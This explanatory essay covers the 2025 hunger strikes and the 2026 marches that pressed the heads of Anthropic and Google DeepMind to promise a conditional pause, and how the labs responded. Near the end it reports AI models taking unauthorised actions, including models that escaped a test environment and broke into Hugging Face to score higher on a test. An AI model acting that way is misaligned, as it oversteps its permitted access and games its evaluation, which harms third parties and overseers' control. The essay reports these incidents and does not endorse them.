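# Personal public pressure on AI lab CEOs as an AI safety protest tactic

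## What did the hunger strikers do in September 2025, and what did they ask for?

Personal pressure is protest that makes a demand of a named leader and asks that person to answer publicly. Some people who fear that advanced AI will end in catastrophe have used it on the heads of AI companies. The best-known cases are two hunger strikes in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and wanted an answer from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him, and wanted a public promise from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Others have since copied them. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of another fast outside Anthropic on 2 December 2026.

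### The companies, their leaders and the fear

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models so far. Amodei worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, before he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). Anthropic makes the Claude models and presents itself as unusually focused on safety research. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Hassabis has run it from London since 2010, when "nothing was working", as he told Fortune (2026).

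Both companies were working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Definitions vary a bit, and Trazzi uses the term for AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in almost every intellectual task.

The usual argument that AI could kill everyone starts from control. If a system outdoes people at everything that matters, they can't rely on outwitting it or switching it off, so their safety depends largely on whether its goals match theirs. Nobody has a proven way to guarantee that match. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example of a powerful AGI whose only instruction is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which gets rid of human beings because doing so helps it make more. The machine doesn't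 need to hate anyone to do this, and Reichstadter told Morgan that it doesn't need to be conscious either.

The strikers themselves also described other routes to disaster. In *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*, SFGATE reported Reichstadter's worry that someone might use AI to make extremely deadly biological weapons, or that AI might gradually displace people from governments and other institutions and use up the resources people need to live. Trazzi's main fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (Trazzi, 2025), an essay dictated to Business Insider, he said that the models of the day could not directly cause a catastrophe, but that AI would more likely than not be automating its own research before 2030.

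Many experts reject this view. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves. Other prominent figures share the fear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, who has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who has put it as high as 20%.

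Hassabis and Amodei, the two men the protesters addressed, had already accepted much of the protesters' case. In May 2023 both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it.

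In an interview on The Logan Bartlett Show, which NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023) dates to 6 October 2023, Amodei gave a 10% to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". NewsBusters exaggerated this into a "one-in-four chance of wiping out humanity", though 25% was the top of his range and his estimate included disasters short of extinction. It was still a remarkable estimate from the head of an AI company, and two years later Reichstadter cited it in his pavement protest against him.

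### San Francisco

Reichstadter was a 45-year-old father of two who had run a jewelry business in Florida. He had met another activist, Sam Kirchner, through Pause AI, a campaign group that forbids its members to break the law. The two wanted to use civil disobedience, so they helped found a separate group, Stop AI, that would. News reports of the strike generally presented Reichstadter as Stop AI's founder. By Morgan's account, though, he had left the group in August 2025 after internal disputes, so he probably wasn't formally acting for it. He was still explaining Stop AI's founding principle and sending viewers to its website in the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*.

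He had staged similar protests before. In April 2022 he also directed his demand at one named person, fasting for two weeks outside the office of Daniella Levine Cava, the mayor of Miami-Dade County, to get her to declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. In February 2025 he took part in protests at OpenAI's headquarters, and he told Business Insider that police had arrested him for chaining the doors shut. He expected to stand trial in September 2025, the month of the strike, but was still waiting when Morgan wrote about him in February 2026.

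Accounts of the Anthropic strike give its start as either 31 August, when Reichstadter ate his last dinner before the strike, or 1 September, when he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's building at 500 Howard Street. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* reports both events. Reichstadter's own count on the chalkboard began on 1 September, and from then on he consumed no calories, only water, electrolytes and vitamins.

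He also handed the security guard in the lobby a letter for Amodei. He told the Standard that he did so on the first day, but Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, gives the date as 2 September. Labor Day, a public holiday, fell on 1 September, which may have contributed to the discrepancy.

He was more or less alone there for the first days. On Friday 12 September, a reporter found him with Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who was considering her own fast. He ended his fast after 30 days, around the end of September. His parting statement was much broader than his letter. According to Morgan, he denounced a "malignant conspiracy" against the safety of the human race, which he said was flourishing under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments".

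### London

Trazzi was 29 and came from Saint-Cloud in France. He had studied computer science and AI in Paris, then worked on AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in April 2024. He later worked as a software engineer before moving into media, where he made a podcast, a documentary on AI policy and short videos for TikTok and YouTube. He was therefore closer to the AI field than Reichstadter was, and he knew how to publicise a story.

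Trazzi began his fast outside DeepMind in London on or about 5 September. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), published around 8 September, reported that he was three days into it, and Remmelt (2025) reposted his announcement on the 6th in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him and said he would stay for one to three weeks unless Google acted. Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that nobody had coordinated the London protest with his own in San Francisco. Trazzi was imitating Reichstadter's protest and openly said he was there to support him.

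Trazzi's fast lasted about a week. On Thursday 11 September he announced that he was stopping, after a fainting episode and on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet carried on without him. Two days later, by now about a week into his own fast, he was on a video call with Reichstadter, who had the longer experience and was coaching him on what to take. (Reichstadter also told him the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.)

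### Two different demands

The strikers' demands differed, though the coverage can make them seem the same. Trazzi asked for a halt on the condition that other companies halted too. The Standard reported that he was asking for this "like Reichstadter", but Reichstadter's demand had no such condition.

In his letter he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do everything in his power to end the race between the labs. When the Standard's reporters asked what he wanted, he said Anthropic should stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to bring about an international halt through negotiation. He also said Amodei should explain why he believes he has the right to risk other people's lives. He told Wilkins, "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation." The explanation had to come from Amodei in person.

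The hunger striker at Anthropic made a very large demand and a smaller one, and meeting the smaller one was enough to end his fast. The smaller demand varied by day. He would stay until the company responded to his concerns, according to Business Insider, until Amodei acknowledged him, according to Wilkins, or until Amodei agreed to a meeting, according to the Standard. By the Standard's account, Amodei could have ended the strike without changing what Anthropic builds.

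Trazzi asked Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. This is a conditional pause commitment, which obliges a lab to stop only if every other major lab credibly does so too. Trazzi stressed that he wanted coordination and was not asking one lab to stop alone.

Trazzi's wording of the promise varied. In his written announcement it covers the *development* of frontier models, while in both Business Insider pieces it covers their *release*. A lab that has only promised not to release models can still train stronger ones and use them internally, and internal use is where Trazzi's own worst case begins, with AI automating AI research. The written version is stricter and a better guide to what he wanted, since the Business Insider versions come from conversation. Still, a company that preferred the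 weaker promise could have cited his own words to support it.

The two men also seem to have wanted different outcomes. Reichstadter explained on day 16 that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, whereas Pause AI would allow it once someone can build it safely. He did not object to AI as such, and told Business Insider that "very limited systems" could do great things. Trazzi was asking for a pause, and his sentence did not specify what should happen after it.

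The San Francisco protest was less personal than the headlines suggest. Reichstadter's public statement, which he posted online on 3 September, doesn't mention Amodei. He addressed it to "Anthropic's management, directors and employees" and called on all of them to stop, to repair the harm already done and to warn the public. His chalkboard message was also addressed to Anthropic. In the letter and the interviews, he named Amodei as the person who owed an answer. I would call it a protest against a company with a personal demand attached. The distinction probably matters, because an engineer walking past the chalkboard was among the people Reichstadter was accusing.

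Trazzi's announcement in London reused most of Reichstadter's text, including the appeal to management, directors and employees, and added a request addressed to Hassabis by name. Sheremet made the same request. Only Hassabis could fulfil it, since a promise about DeepMind's future models would mean little from anyone below him.

### What the labs said

Neither company immediately replied when Business Insider asked for comment in the first week. DeepMind's communications director did give The Verge a statement. Anthropic had still not commented publicly on the hunger striker outside its office when the Standard's reporters visited in mid-September.

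Amodei did discuss risk publicly. On 17 September, the seventeenth day of Reichstadter's fast, an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. That was the top of his range from 2023. Reichstadter had never disputed that Amodei saw the danger. He wanted Amodei to explain in person what gave him the right to go ahead anyway.

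The strike led to no such meeting, as far as published accounts show, and Hassabis did not give Trazzi the requested sentence that autumn. In February 2026, Morgan wrote that Anthropic and DeepMind had not responded at all. That is slightly too strong for DeepMind, whose press office gave The Verge a statement, but the statement fell short of what either striker had asked for.

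## How is pressure on one executive supposed to change what a lab does?

A hunger striker has no seat on a lab's board and supplies nothing the lab needs, so the strike can change what the lab builds only by influencing someone else's decision. Campaigners call an account of how that would happen a theory of change. People who argued about the 2025 hunger strikes often had different theories of change in mind.

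A hunger strike aimed at a lab's leader could work in four ways. The leader might give in to end the striker's suffering (coercion). A leader who has admitted the danger might look bad if he ignores someone who acts on it (consistency). Press coverage might bring the risk to people who hadn't thought much about it (attention). Other people might join in, or one leader's answer might isolate the leaders who stay silent (example). Coercion is the least plausible of the four here, although it is the obvious reading of a hunger strike.

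### Can a striker force a lab leader's hand?

*The Right to Hunger Strike* (Delmas, 2023) points out that a mugger demands your money or your life, while the hunger striker's threat is "your money or my life!" This threat works only if the target has some stake in the striker's survival. Prison authorities have one because they owe a duty of care to the people they lock up, and a starving prisoner makes that duty very hard to carry out. Anthropic and Google DeepMind owed no comparable duty to the men on hunger strike outside their offices, who were free to eat at any time. Delmas writes about prisons, not companies, but if she is right, a lab leader should be much harder to coerce than a prison governor.

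The strikers' threat was also fairly mild. The Nation's *Starving for Justice* quotes the sociologist Stephen Scanlan, who said that targets typically concede once a striker might really die. According to the article, a fasting body usually begins to break down after about forty days. Reichstadter, who lasted longest, stopped before then, and Sheremet decided beforehand to fast for only one to three weeks, which nobody could take as a threat to starve to death.

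One critic, who had spoken to Trazzi before he started, argued that DeepMind should refuse him whether or not he was willing to die. If he was unwilling, his threat was empty, and if he was willing and died, he would have made things worse, because he could do more about AI risk alive. The usual reason for refusing even a sincere striker is precedent. Delmas quotes an Australian immigration minister who described one asylum-seeker's fast as emotional blackmail and said that giving in would bring hundreds or thousands more. If a lab halted its research for one person prepared to die, it would have to expect another, who might want the opposite.

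Hunger strikers have rarely had to carry out their threat to starve to death. Biggs, in *Hunger Strikes by Suffragettes and Irish Republicans, 1909-1923*, estimates that at least 10,000 Irish Republicans went on hunger strike in that period, of whom six died. In the vast majority of cases, either the prisoner or the authorities backed down. But strikers who announce an end date will find it hard to make the other side back down first, because the other side can wait.

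So the dilemma rules out coercion, at least for a demand as large as halting a lab's main work. The other three routes are unaffected, because none of them depends on anyone believing that the striker will die. The dilemma also doesn't fully apply to Reichstadter's smaller demand for a meeting, which Amodei could have granted out of kindness.

### Do hunger strikes win concessions?

Hunger strikes succeed surprisingly often, at least against governments. *Starving for change* (Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm, 2008) collected hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 out of the New York Times, Keesing's Worldwide Online and The Economist, and found that they were typically small, brief and "relatively successful tactics against the state". Delmas describes the sample as thousands of strikes and reports that 75.5% had positive outcomes overall, and that strikes in prison, which made up 31.9% of the total,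 succeeded 48.6% of the time.

If those percentages all describe the same set of strikes, about 88% of strikes outside prisons had positive outcomes. That fits poorly with the duty-of-care explanation, because strikers did best where no jailer had to keep them alive. It also looks encouraging for people fasting outside an office.

It probably shouldn't encourage them much. The sample contains only strikes that a few large publications reported, so it leaves out people who fasted unnoticed and gave up. The finding of success is also about strikes aimed at states. A government can free a prisoner or improve conditions in a jail and carry on governing, whereas Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to give up its main business.

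Hagesæter's master's thesis, *Achieving justice by starvation* (2014), modelled whether media-reported hunger strikes ended in concession, surrender or death, or were forcibly stopped. Coalition governments conceded more readily, states learned from earlier strikes how to avoid deaths, and strikers had slightly better chances in non-democracies. It is unclear what these findings imply for a company with one chief executive.

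*When Costs are Benefits* (Biggs 2014) describes a closer precedent, a fast that put pressure on private employers. In 1918 Gandhi stopped eating during a lockout of textile workers in Ahmedabad, and after two days the two sides reached a compromise. But unlike Reichstadter, who had no workforce supporting him, Gandhi was already leading the workers in the dispute, and he fasted mainly to strengthen the resolve of those who were drifting back to the mills.

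Michael Dickens, who had reviewed the research on large nonviolent protests, was about 90% confident that they work. He was very uncertain about hunger strikes, which he thought were different enough that this evidence might not apply. He also thought that many of his fellow effective altruists were too quick to call hunger strikes useless. Both his uncertainty and his criticism seem right, given the evidence above.

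### A demand the target could grant

Mikhail Samin, who also campaigns on AI risk, had talked to Reichstadter before the San Francisco fast and was not convinced. In September 2025 he wrote that he respected the strikers' courage but wished they hadn't started. He thought a hunger strike could be powerful when the target could realistically grant the demand, the public already sees the cause as legitimate, and the striker has a group of supporters. He didn't think these strikes met those conditions. He argued that AI companies would not change course for a handful of outsiders and that the American press rarely gives hunger strikes wide coverage. Even with wide coverage, someone new to the idea that AI might kill everyone would not learn the reasons for it from a fast, and could easily end up thinking it more marginal than before. He also suspected that the strikers had acted on a feeling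 without working out how the strike would help.

Trazzi replied while still on strike. He said most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him, and Samin agreed. Trazzi thought Hassabis could grant his demand, because a promise to halt if everyone else halted was consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. He cited two Business Insider pieces and three interviews he had given in the previous 24 hours as evidence of media coverage. He also said passers-by had encouraged him, including employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony. He denied acting on impulse and offered to revisit the argument at the end of the year. Samin invited him to post predictions in advance, and said he would change his mind somewhat if a piece with a good message went viral in the US.

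A few hours before his fast began, Trazzi had given some of his reasoning in a comment on why Anthropic was a better target than OpenAI. He accepted that Anthropic was the more careful company, and this was partly why he preferred it. Amodei had said repeatedly on a podcast that he had done more than any other lab chief to speak publicly about the risks, so Trazzi thought he would look inconsistent if he acted against a man fasting over those same risks. Trazzi also expected a hunger striker at Anthropic to start more debate among the staff, and thought a meeting with the leadership was more likely there than at OpenAI, where Stop AI's earlier protests had got its members into trouble. Samin thought these reasons were fairly obvious and still saw no worked-out plan.

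The consistency argument has a flaw, because a leader who believes that AI may be catastrophic can also believe that his rivals will build it whatever he does. He can then admit the danger and keep going without contradicting himself. Amodei repeated his estimate of the danger during Reichstadter's fast, and nobody seems to have forced him to choose between standing by it and running the company.

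Trazzi's demand deals with this better than Reichstadter's. A leader who continues only because rivals do should have no trouble promising to stop if they stop. If he refuses, people can fairly ask what his other reasons are.

Samin objected that the promise would never take effect, because the major labs will not all stop unless governments make them. It would therefore be useful only as a statement of DeepMind's position. He asked why the strikers didn't demand that the labs ask the US government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. Another commenter replied that the demand was clever because DeepMind's rivals wouldn't agree, so DeepMind could make the promise while giving up almost nothing, and people campaigning for a pause would get a lot of publicity.

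Some research supports making demands that are easy to meet. Vüllers and Schwarz studied 814 protest announcements by 299 organisations and found that the government made concessions when it could easily meet the demands. It also conceded when it saw the announced protest as a credible threat, such as a union action that would disrupt daily life for much of the electorate. Trazzi's demand was easy to meet, but his protest did not pose that kind of threat.

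### When is a conditional promise worth having?

How pressure on one executive would change what a lab does depends on what the lab expects to gain by racing while the others stop. To illustrate this, consider a made-up game in which two labs each either pause or race. Each pair of numbers gives Lab A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better for that lab.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
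| **Lab A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing, so A pauses. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so A races. Each lab does best by matching the other, and both prefer pausing together to racing together. A lab can safely commit to pausing if the other does, because it never gains by breaking that commitment. The commitment is also useful, since the labs may be racing only because they doubt each other. Let *p* be the chance that B pauses. A expects 3*p* from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing, so A should pause if *p* is above one half. A believable public promise can raise *p* above that threshold.

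More labs make this harder, and Trazzi's condition covered all the other major companies. Suppose there are four of them, each has an independent 80% chance of stopping, and the pause fails if any one continues. The chance that all four stop is then only about 41%, and with the same payoffs a lab should keep racing.

Racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does if the lone racer's payoff rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because the lab thinks that being the only company with the most advanced AI would bring it enormous wealth or power. Racing then earns 4 rather than 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. They might still both make the promise, but each would gain by breaking it.

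For the promise to hold, somebody has to verify that the labs have stopped and punish any that haven't. A lab gains 1 point by cheating (4 instead of 3), so the expected penalty has to be more than 1 point. If inspectors catch half the cheats, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

Samin's objection fits this second version, with governments as the obvious enforcers. The commenter who liked the easy promise could accept all of that, because the promise was meant to win publicity and establish a position. Leaders who had publicly made it would then find it harder to oppose a government that offered to enforce it. The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the leader thinks the technology is. A leader who thinks the winner of the race might well die along with everyone else has little reason to value winning alone at 4.

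### Attention from whom?

A hunger strike usually has an audience as well as a target. *The Warden's Dilemma as Nested Game* (Denny, 2019) models the tactic as a three-party contest in which third parties affect how the striker and the authorities behave. A striker with almost no direct leverage relies mostly on the influence of those third parties.

Biggs gives the most detailed account of how suffering might move an audience. He separates *voluntary sacrifice*, where protesters choose to bear a cost for a cause, from *unequal harm*, where the powerful hurt people who don't hit back. The police beatings of Indian and American civil rights marchers combined the two. The strikers outside the labs showed only voluntary sacrifice, because neither company did anything to them.

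That affects whom the strikes could reach. Biggs lists seven mechanisms and thinks four matter most in practice. Two of those require unequal harm, including the main one that turns a disinterested public against a regime. The other two work on people who already sympathise, by convincing them that the protester is sincere and making them feel some obligation to contribute too. If Biggs is right, a fast outside a lab should be better at recruiting people who already worry about AI than at persuading others to worry. He also says that observers are more likely to see an act as a sacrifice if they already think the cause is legitimate, and may otherwise decide that the protester is deranged. This is close to Samin's point about legitimacy.

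The strikes did get press coverage, including in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, according to Trazzi's *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026). Elsewhere he adds Le Monde. That is a lot of coverage for three people. In 2013, when there were dozens or perhaps hundreds of sustained hunger strikes around the world, The Nation complained that the mainstream press had hardly noticed the trend outside Guantánamo and California. That September, a protester underwent force-feeding in front of the White House to show what Guantánamo prisoners went through, but still drew little national coverage, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013).

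Samin was therefore too pessimistic about whether reporters would come. But his own test was harder, and a list of outlets doesn't show whether readers came away more worried about AI or just puzzled by the men in front of the building. He also argued that attention is a poor goal because the press also covers cranks. One defender of the strikes suggested a few rough checks instead: whether attention is coming, whether it is generally positive, and whether the protester is lying or breaking the law.

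Trazzi's follow-up to Samin was a 22-minute documentary, which he posted on 8 January 2026. In *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter*, he says it cost about $13,500 and drew 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, and he calls it quite successful. That averages slightly under two minutes a view, so most viewers can't have seen much of the argument. Because Trazzi made the film about his own strike, it is also better evidence of what he was trying to do than of what he achieved.

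### Getting others to act

According to the critic who posed the dilemma, Trazzi's theory of change before the strike was basically that if he did it, others might too. He was right about that, since Sheremet joined him and Callender later took up the tactic. One would also expect this from Biggs's account.

Another commenter thought this a weak defence, arguing that new strikers who are also unwilling to die can't coerce anyone either, while the first striker has drawn any who are willing into more danger than he accepted himself. The objection about coercion only applies to someone who is relying on it, since a growing number of strikers could still attract attention without frightening any executive into a concession. The objection about danger is more serious, given that Trazzi himself stopped after fainting. Gandhi forbade others to join his fast in 1918.

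A response from one executive could also put pressure on the others. One commenter argued that the strikers needed only one chief executive to respond, because the others would then look bad for saying nothing. Samin doubted that an answer from Hassabis would by itself do much to Amodei's reputation, but said it might lead a journalist to ask Amodei the same question. Amodei could then no longer act as if he hadn't heard it.

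Trazzi thinks his film may have worked a bit like this on Hassabis, who told a journalist a couple of weeks after its release that he would pause if everyone else did. Friends at DeepMind had sent Trazzi comments about the film, so he assumes that people at the company watched it and that this either put pressure on Hassabis or led the journalist to ask about a pause. Either is possible, but Trazzi offers no evidence from Hassabis or the journalist, and the timing alone doesn't show that the film had an effect.

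## Have lab leaders since given the protesters what they asked for?

Lab leaders have not met the demands in the form the protesters wanted. During 2026, several heads of AI labs began to talk about slowing down, and two labs halted some of their training for a few weeks. But the closest statement to a conditional pause commitment is one sentence from Anthropic, which uses the word "expect" and so states an expectation rather than a promise.

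### Two answers at Davos

The first answer came in January, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in work on bigger models, so that regulators and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied.

Robert Wright's newsletter, which the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces, gives more of Hassabis's answer. He said he was already "on record" as hoping that the world's best researchers would take the last steps to AGI together, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva. He also said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

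Hassabis's support for a pause delighted campaigners. PauseAI (2026) cited it at a London protest in February as a sign that a pause was more likely than people think. But Chang had asked whether Hassabis would *advocate* a pause. He could do that without promising that DeepMind would stop, and he stated only a preference. Wright thought this was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the competitors to agree soon.

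Amodei shared a stage with Hassabis at the same meeting. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said he wished the world had the five to ten years Hassabis expected before AGI, rather than the one or two he himself thought possible. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, and it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". He wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China. The race, he said, would then be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

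That explains why Anthropic won't slow down alone. It is a weaker reason for refusing a conditional promise, because Trazzi's condition covers Chinese labs too, so Anthropic wouldn't have to pause unless they did.

### Marching on three companies

Trazzi later targeted more CEOs through a group called Stop the AI Race, which marched through San Francisco to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI on 21 March. The group wanted Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to commit publicly to pausing if every other lab did the same. Stop The AI Race (2026) told supporters that Hassabis had already said he was open to this, and that the same commitment had been the main request of the DeepMind protest.

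The organisers quoted Amodei less carefully. They reported him as saying he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The transcript has "work out" instead, though it was produced by speech-recognition software and may contain small errors. The organisers also left out the chip ban that his confidence depended on. He does not promise to stop in either version.

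The organisers also told supporters that in February Anthropic had "quietly dropped" a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026) identifies the commitment as part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Rallies' *Anthropic's Pause Proposal Questioned After February Policy Reversal and Trillion-Dollar IPO Plans* (2026), an item on an investor news feed, also mentions a February reversal and attributes it to competitive pressure. The organisers quoted neither the old wording nor the new, so their notice is weak evidence of exactly what Anthropic gave up.

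If they described it correctly, the old commitment was also more demanding than what Trazzi was asking for, because it would have required Anthropic to stop based on what its own models could do, even if its rivals carried on. A company that had recently withdrawn the harder promise might find the easier one attractive, but the protesters would then have reason to wonder how long it would last.

Two days before the march, Trazzi expected about 140 people. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" outside Anthropic, where the march began, while Futurism reported nearly 200 there. Trazzi told Campbell he thought they could enforce the conditional pause once everyone had agreed to it. Futurism's report opened by describing a call for a complete stop to AI development, leaving out the condition that was supposed to make the demand easy to grant.

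### "We expect that we would"

Anthropic went further on 4 June, arguing in a report on recursive self-improvement that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier models. According to Pigman, in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, the company thought a real pause would require several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules they could all verify. Anthropic compared this to nuclear arms control but thought it would be harder, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The headline on Pigman's article overstates the proposal, since Anthropic was asking for the means to pause later.

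Anthropic went further in one sentence, writing that if systems for verifying a pause existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The writer Robin Sloan quoted the passage in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) and thought it had the spirit of the protesters' demand, apart from a few extra clauses.

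He has a point. In the March notice, the protesters asked each leader, "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?", and Anthropic's sentence is a fair answer, a probable yes. Its requirement for verification isn't much of an evasion, since the protesters themselves wanted the other labs to stop "credibly".

But the sentence states only an expectation, so Anthropic could carry on after everyone else had stopped without breaking a promise. Trazzi himself wrote in July that chief executives who say "expects" aren't actually committing. The sentence also came from the Anthropic Institute, a body within the company, whereas the protesters had asked for Amodei's own word.

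He was advertising a larger march at the time. On 11 July, protesters walked from OpenAI's office to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked the chief executives to commit to stopping if every other major AI company "and China" also stopped. Trazzi had forecast about 200 people from 13 groups. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gave no exact figure, and Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds". The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Trazzi quoted, estimated that about half the participants came from the AI safety world and half from other groups, such as those opposing data centres.

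Sloan said he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He came to this one because it had a goal that someone could conceivably meet.

### Requests to Washington

Semafor reported in July that Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a standards body, with labs sharing new models with it 30 days before launch. If major risks came to light, the frontier labs could coordinate a "slowdown". This was more concrete than his answer at Davos in January, but he was mainly calling on government to act. The slowdown would also begin after someone found a serious danger, whereas the pause he was asked about in January would begin once the other companies were willing.

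On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

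Amodei's signature is the clearest public act by any of the leaders the protesters had named, but he signed a request for tools. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one.

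Altman spoke in similar terms. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable" with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the statement. Mowshowitz noticed that one major lab, xAI, was conspicuously missing from the signatures. That is a serious gap, because the protesters' demand depends on every lab.

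The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted one critic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Two companies later did so to a limited extent. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced both decisions to incidents in which the companies' own models had taken unauthorised actions.

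The labs halted some work without having made the promise or waiting for every rival to join them. This shows that a lab can stop part of its training and survive. It is weaker evidence about whether they would accept a long pause, since each company was fixing a particular problem and meant to start again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

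### Did the protests cause any of this?

The protesters can point to the order of events. Trazzi asked for a conditional promise in September 2025, and Hassabis spoke favourably of a conditional pause four months later. Stop the AI Race rallied outside Anthropic in March, and in June the company published a sentence structured much like the demand.

The resemblance is weaker evidence of the protesters' influence than it looks, because anyone who is willing to slow down but afraid of losing a race will arrive at "we'll stop if they do". Hassabis also said he had long wanted a joint final stage. That does not fully settle the matter, because he was "on record" about a CERN for AI, which is a shared laboratory, not a pause. The strike and Trazzi's film may have helped get him asked the narrower question about a pause, but they are unlikely to be the source of his underlying view.

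The leaders gave other reasons for what they said later. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement as its reason for supporting "Pacing the Frontier". Altman cited a security breach. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. He said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally". Hassabis, Amodei and Altman did not credit a march or a fast in any of these remarks. They might not have done so even if the protests had influenced them, because admitting it would invite more protests.

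A better test is to compare the leaders with one another. The March protesters made the same demand of Amodei, Altman and Musk on the same afternoon. Anthropic, which had talked about catastrophic risk for years, came closest to granting it within eleven weeks. Altman's best-known remarks came after the breach, four months later. Musk's company was missing from the July statement. If the march had been the main cause, the three should have responded more similarly. Their actions fit better with what each already believed and what had gone wrong in his own lab.

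The breach can't explain everything, because Anthropic's June report came almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Axios traced the change of mood to a series of disclosures that began in April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By June, Anthropic was also reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. This was the early stage of the process Trazzi had gone on hunger strike over, and the companies could see it in their own work.

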